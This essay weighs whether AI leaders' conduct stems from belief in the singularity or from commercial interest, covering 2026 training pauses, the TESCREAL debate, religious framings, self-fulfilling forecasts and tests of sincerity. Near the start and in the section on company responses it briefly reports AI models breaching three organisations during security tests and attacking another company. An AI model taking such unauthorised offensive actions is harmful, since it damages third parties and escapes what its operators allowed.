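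In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies stopped particular activities for weeks, fixed what they thought was wrong and resumed. That may be the right response to a fault, but it wasn't the kind of pause that the signatories of the 2025 letter wanted, and it doesn't give society much time to prepare for superintelligence.

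### Meta and the White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's stance was therefore that a company should fix its own product and release it when it is ready. A company can take this stance without any view about the singularity, as makers of cars and medicines do.

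Zuckerberg's position also shows why not signing open letters is weak evidence about conduct. Meta executives did not sign the 2023 statement, but the company held back a model in 2026. A few dozen Meta employees, including its chief scientist for AI, signed "Pacing the Frontier", so views within the company vary.

The White House accord of 29 September contained milder commitments than Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk all signed it, so signing does not distinguish believers from sceptics. The accord probably requires little that any of them objects to.

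### What the companies responded to

Leaders' beliefs about the danger don't directly determine how careful their companies are. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started, but OpenAI paused its training only in July 2026, after its models had attacked another company. The attack can explain the timing of the pause, while a belief he had held for years can't.

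Belief may still explain why OpenAI reacted so strongly. A chief executive who expected AI to remain an ordinary product could have treated the attack as an embarrassing bug, apologised and carried on training. One who expects machines to surpass people has more reason to see it as an early warning. Testing this would require a similar incident at a company whose leader rejects the singularity, and ideally more than one. Meta's delay suggests that a company can hold back a model even if its leader doesn't believe in the singularity, but Zuckerberg's statements haven't been checked for such beliefs, and the problems with Muse may have been quite different from OpenAI's.

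Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism is the best evidence that belief matters. Anthropic made the call in June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it wasn't waiting for an accident. It based the call on a forecast that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors, with Claude already writing more than 80% of the company's code. But Anthropic was asking others to build the mechanism, and it kept training in the meantime. Belief seems to have affected what leaders asked for before it affected what their companies did.

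Competition helps explain why the pauses were short. "Pacing the Frontier" described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Anthropic's revised policy made the company's lead over competitors part of the decision. The money involved adds to the pressure. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. But the length of a pause doesn't prove that competition ended it, since the engineers may have needed only two weeks to fix the problem.

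Governments could delay companies whatever the companies' leaders believed. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting powerful models before the letter appeared. Anthropic suspended two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These interventions lasted about as long as the voluntary pauses, but they limited who could use a finished model and didn't stop anyone from training the next one.

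State laws haven't settled the matter either. In September 2026, the legislators who led the writing of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to work together voluntarily, even though they had more reason than most to praise what legislation could do. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), described coordinated efforts to pace development as "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe.

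## Whether belief or commercial interest explains leaders' conduct

Emails from OpenAI's early years show people who feared what AGI might do and also thought about getting rich, sometimes in the same message. Critics often explain the industry's conduct mainly by either belief or commercial interest. Some argue that leaders pursue AGI because of an ideology, or something close to a religion. Others think leaders talk about superintelligence because it is good for business.

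### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks that they treat as one bundle. The definitions below mostly follow *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay criticising the term.

- Transhumanism, as defined earlier
- Extropianism: people should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman minds
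- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term
- Cosmism, which is nearly the same as extropianism
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide
- Effective altruism: a community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible
- Longtermism: effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

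Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the push for AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven outlooks in the TESCREAL bundle have common roots, because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism and the others are closely connected to it. The communities also overlap, promise both paradise and doom, and share a preoccupation with IQ that Gebru and Torres trace to the early eugenicists.

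Gebru and Torres's claim about funding is the part of their argument most relevant to explaining leaders' conduct. They name eight current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Altman, who they say have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies. The documented early funding for DeepMind and OpenAI came to less than $150 million, so nearly all of the tens of billions must have gone to other causes or arrived later, when investors with no interest in posthumans were also buying shares.

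Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, but their thesis can still stand because a handful of founders and funders can set the direction for thousands of employees. *Émile P. Torres*, a profile on Data & Society's website, credits the ideologies with an integral role in "launching, sustaining, and accelerating" the AGI race. The claim about launching is the best supported. But the founders' emails mostly show one belief, that AGI was coming and Google might get it first, and a person can believe that without accepting the other six parts of the bundle. It is harder to credit ideology with sustaining the race, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has shareholders who want it to continue.

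### Replies to the thesis

Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that the future will get very strange very quickly. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume this, but Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. Brennan argues that Torres too often treats the premises of a debate as a creed that everyone in the debate accepts.

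Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* calls Yudkowsky a TESCREAList and reports that he endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay AGI. Because the label also covers Andreessen, it can't explain or predict whether somebody will build AGI or try to stop it.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the criticisms of technology billionaires but argue that Gebru and Torres present dissimilar philosophies as a sinister whole and ignore the progressive wing of each. According to the summary of the reply on Kris Yotam's wiki, some of the philosophies also have mutually exclusive tenets. Hughes, whose reader survey found that many transhumanists dismissed singularitarianism, runs a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, so he has an interest in defending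 it. He and Sennesh were still discussing the acronym's faults two years later on the Bungacast episode *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

"Conspiracy theory" seems too strong. The overlap between these communities is public, and several of their best-known members would accept most of the labels. The point about incompatible tenets is better, because a bundle of beliefs can't cause an action when those beliefs imply opposite actions.

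The argument from ancestry is weaker still, because an idea's origins don't show whether it is false. Francis Galton's views on eugenics, for example, have no bearing on whether superintelligence will arrive by 2035. With enough effort, a critic can also find disreputable origins for almost any opinion. The satirical forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* illustrates the problem by applying the same method to the critics. It gives them a long acronym of their own, with letters for "Therapeutic", "Localist" and so on, and traces their outlook to Catholic and royalist polemics against Calvinism.

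Gebru and Torres could answer that they also object to what AGI companies do now. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. That is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on any link between AGI and eugenics.

Shared vocabulary and citations are also poor evidence of belief. In 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to align himself fully with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). But people cite Bostrom for many reasons, including that he wrote the best-known book on the subject.

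### The singularity as religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offered a related explanation in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, believers feel alienated from a corrupt world. They expect God to end it soon, create a perfect one and raise the righteous in purified bodies. Geraci found the same structure in popular books about AI by authors such as Ray Kurzweil. In these books, evolution or the momentum of technology takes the place of God, and uploading minds into machines takes the place of bodily resurrection.

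Kurzweil fits this description well. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that he extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny". He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

Other leaders also use religious language. La Nación's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* reports that Thiel, in a series of private speeches, described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science. Jeremy Nixon, who founded an AI hub called AGI House, compared AI to the Second Coming. The article accepts that fear of rivals is a sensible reason to build something dangerous, but argues that it doesn't fully explain why the industry talks so calmly about the apocalypse, and that hopes of escaping death or leaving Earth must be part of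 the reason. Bucar (2026) likewise argues in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that leaders' beliefs about how history ends are shaping AI development.

People inside the industry do not necessarily take religious language about AI literally. The Free Press' *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* describes a running joke at Bay Area parties that AI researchers are "building God". The writer has met nobody who means it literally, and interprets it as shorthand for how powerful later systems could become. Religious language can also be deliberate advertising. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Will Manidis complaining that the technology industry has failed to produce a coherent "apologetic", the theological term for a reasoned defence of the faith. He wants one because the public is turning against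 AI. A leader who followed his advice would use more religious language without any change in belief.

Geraci's comparison explains why the singularity appeals to people, but it doesn't show that they believe in it for that reason. A doctor who promises to cure a fatal disease also offers salvation from death, and patients may believe the promise because the treatment has worked for others.

Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, reports that Yudkowsky declared in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, then changed the date to 2025, and also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. Changing the date doesn't show whether he was thinking like a sect member or a scientist, because sects move their doomsdays and scientists with bad models also revise failed predictions. However, Yudkowsky also changed his mind about whether he wanted the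 singularity to happen, which sects rarely do.

### Philosophies of history

Fisher and Severini reject the idea that people disagree about AI's future mainly because some understand the technology better. They divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, and weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions, while strong skeptics think nobody can make useful ones.

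On their account, the camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. They say the third depends on how fast innovations grow relative to bottlenecks. Progress leads to a singularity if innovations grow faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and stalls if bottlenecks grow faster.

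Both sides of the singularity debate have made wrong predictions by extending curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, believes that growth follows S-shaped curves, and in 2005 he predicted that internet use would level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and rising.

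Fisher and Severini's criticism of expert surveys is their most useful argument for judging leaders. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates all endorsed, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, including one he had run himself. But Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those asked replied, that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and that people who think AGI is a silly topic were unlikely to answer. Some experts may also have given a date because they had absorbed Kurzweil's curves, in which case the survey results partly repeat his forecast.

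The objection is weaker against AI Impacts' surveys, which draw names from published papers, although most of the people contacted don't reply either. Fisher and Severini also go too far when they say that none of their three questions can have a scientific answer. Whether AI research is speeding up can partly be measured, and METR's report on Anthropic, published after their paper, includes some measurements. The report can't settle what will happen over the next thirty years, but it should shift the views of reasonable people on either side.

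If Fisher and Severini are even partly right, leaders can sincerely believe something without knowing it. A chief executive may honestly expect superintelligence in 2030 and spend $50 billion on that expectation, having mistaken a view about the course of history for an engineering judgement.

### The commercial explanation

Commercial interest can explain leaders' conduct regardless of what they believe. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital before they make a profit. They compete for a small number of researchers, and governments can help them with power supplies, export rules and contracts. A forecast that AGI is five years away helps with all of this. An investor who believes it is more likely to accept years of losses, a researcher is more likely to join now rather than later, and a minister is more likely to agree to talk to the company.

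Warning about AI can be commercially useful, because saying that a product might end civilisation also implies that it works. Spider's Web's *Dolina Krzemowa nagle przestraszyła się AI* (2026), a Polish opinion column, notes that people who were recently raising billions for data centres now sign petitions about extinction. It argues that fear of China is especially valuable because it attracts investors and wins subsidies and tax relief. Fisher and Severini quote a narrower accusation by Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that some chief executives who warn about AI "stand to make more money" if regulation protects them from startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen has a financial interest in opposing such regulation because he invests in startups.

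Musk may be the best example of a leader whose forecasts serve his commercial interests. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn notes that Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 is convenient for someone who sells cars, rockets and AI, because it implies that his customers needn't worry about keeping their money. Kahn thinks this is also religion, and compares Musk to a preacher who collects tithes because the millennium is near. The religious and commercial explanations can overlap, since preachers also need income.

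Gebru and Torres also use commercial interest to explain leaders' conduct. They argue that calling AGI a safety problem lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products and avoid accountability. A company could do this even if its leaders had never heard of transhumanism.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that policymakers often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a "marketing ploy", while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as a serious goal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar claim. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon put the chance at about 10%, and O'Connell writes that Anthropic's chief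 executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed. These statements are good evidence that many staff are sincere, but weaker evidence about the people who set the budgets. Amodei spoke publicly while running a company, so commercial interest may have influenced what he said.

The commercial explanation is also hard to test, which its supporters rarely mention. If optimism and alarm both attract investors, and calls for regulation keep out competitors, then no public statement could count as evidence against it. Its supporters need to specify what a leader acting from commercial interest would not do.

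### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. If investors believe an early date, they pay for chips and researchers, which speeds up the research and makes that date more plausible. Competition adds to this effect. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

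A simple model shows when this works. Suppose AGI requires W units of work, and the industry does r(T) units a year when people believe that AGI is T years away. AGI then arrives after W ÷ r(T) years, and the forecast fulfils itself exactly if

W ÷ r(T) = T

In an invented example, AGI requires 100 units of work (W). If nobody expects AGI and the industry does four units a year, it takes 25 years. If a forecast of ten years raises enough money for ten units a year, AGI arrives in ten years and the forecaster appears to have foreseen it. A forecast of five years might raise the pace only to 12 units a year, because chip factories take time to build. AGI would then arrive after a little over eight years, later than forecast but almost 17 years earlier than if nobody had expected it.

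Belief in a singularity can't help bring one about if the methods people are funding can't produce it, however much work they do. A forecast can also turn out wrong because of its own effects. If warnings frighten governments into delaying the work, progress slows and the predicted date passes without a singularity.

Nobody seems to have measured how much leaders' beliefs have sped up AI development. Fisher and Severini argue that the effect exists but offer no data. The OpenAI founders' emails show belief influencing particular actions, such as Ilya Sutskever's request for more chips because he expected AGI within a decade, but they don't show how much faster the whole industry moved as a result.

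A study of whether forecasts attract investment would have to separate their effect from that of technical news, because leaders tend to announce early dates just after impressive results, and investors may be responding to the results. AI Impacts provided a possible test when it waited until September 2026 to publish the earlier date that researchers had given in its December 2024 survey. The answers were old and contained no technical news, so a rise in AI funding just after publication would be evidence that forecasts themselves attract investment, though weak evidence because there was a lot of other AI news that month.

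### Four tests

Four questions can help to tell conviction from interest in a particular leader.

| Test | A convinced leader | A leader acting from interest |
|---|---|---|
| Did the view come before the financial stake? | Held it before there was money in it | Adopted it with the stake or afterwards |
| Do private words match public ones? | Gives the same forecast in both | Is bolder in public |
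| Did the person accept a cost for it? | Gives up money, control or time | Drops the view when acting on it is expensive |
| Do stated dates move with fundraising? | Changes dates after technical news | Brings dates forward when raising money |

Musk and Altman have left the most evidence, thanks largely to the lawsuit between them.

Commercial interest probably doesn't explain **Musk's** early warnings about digital superintelligence. He was making them almost nine years before he founded xAI, and his early stake in DeepMind was trivial for him. But if his October 2026 post about bootloaders really did welcome machine successors, he changed his mind after he owned an AI company, so commercial interest could have influenced his later view.

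Elon Musk's private words roughly match his public ones. His 2016 email about DeepMind's chances was alarmed but not absurd. However, OpenAI, later his opponent in court, chose to publish it, so it may not be typical of what he said in private.

He also donated money to OpenAI and received no shares in return. But the donations were small relative to his fortune, and the control he sought would have been worth far more.

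The fourth test does not clearly favor either explanation. Between late 2024 and July 2026, he moved his date for AI to exceed all humans combined about a year later, which a fundraiser would not want to do. But both forecasts put the date roughly five years away. A forecast that stays five years away is ideal for selling shares, and a sincere, persistent optimist would also make one.

**Altman** passes the first test with a reservation. His May 2015 email to Musk shows that, before OpenAI existed, he thought AI was unstoppable. But he was already running Y Combinator, and startup investors gain from excitement about any new technology.

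That email also shows the problem with the second test, which is that a private message can still be a pitch. Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted. A diary or a message to a friend who couldn't fund him would be much better evidence, but none of Altman's has become public.

On the third test, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 cost it money, but they followed serious security failures, and continuing might have cost more. Coxon's case is clearer because NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his equity vested, so he seems to have given up his own money for his opinion. No comparably clear sacrifice by Altman is on record.

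The fourth test doesn't work for him because his forecasts were about different events. Even if they had all been about the same event, chance would be hard to rule out. If a company raises money every six months and each round takes three months, it is fundraising half the time, so there is a one in four chance that two changes to a forecast date would both fall during fundraising.

### Where the tests fail

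All four tests check whether a leader's belief is sincere, but a sincere leader can still act from commercial interest. Someone may have believed in superintelligence since he was 15 and still release a product early because a rival is about to release one. According to Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* that science fiction and comic books shaped the early views of Silicon Valley's elite. If so, many leaders would easily pass the first test, but that would not explain their later business decisions.

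Interest can also change what people honestly believe. A founder who has spent ten years and billions of investors' dollars on AGI has a motive to find the evidence for it convincing. His private writing would then match his public statements, even though interest had shaped his belief. The cost test has a related flaw, because a person who expects to own part of a superintelligence may see a lost salary as a cheap investment.

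The most serious difficulty in separating belief from commercial interest is that investors choose whom to fund. Suppose 100 people pitch AGI companies, of whom 20 sincerely expect AGI soon and 80 are pretending. Investors find the sincere people more persuasive, so they fund half of the believers but only one in 20 of the pretenders. Ten believers and four pretenders would then be running AGI companies, so about 70% of these founders would be sincere, up from 20% of those who pitched, even if every investor cared only about returns. Most of the founders would want to build AGI because they believed in it, but they would have the money to do so because of investors' commercial interest.
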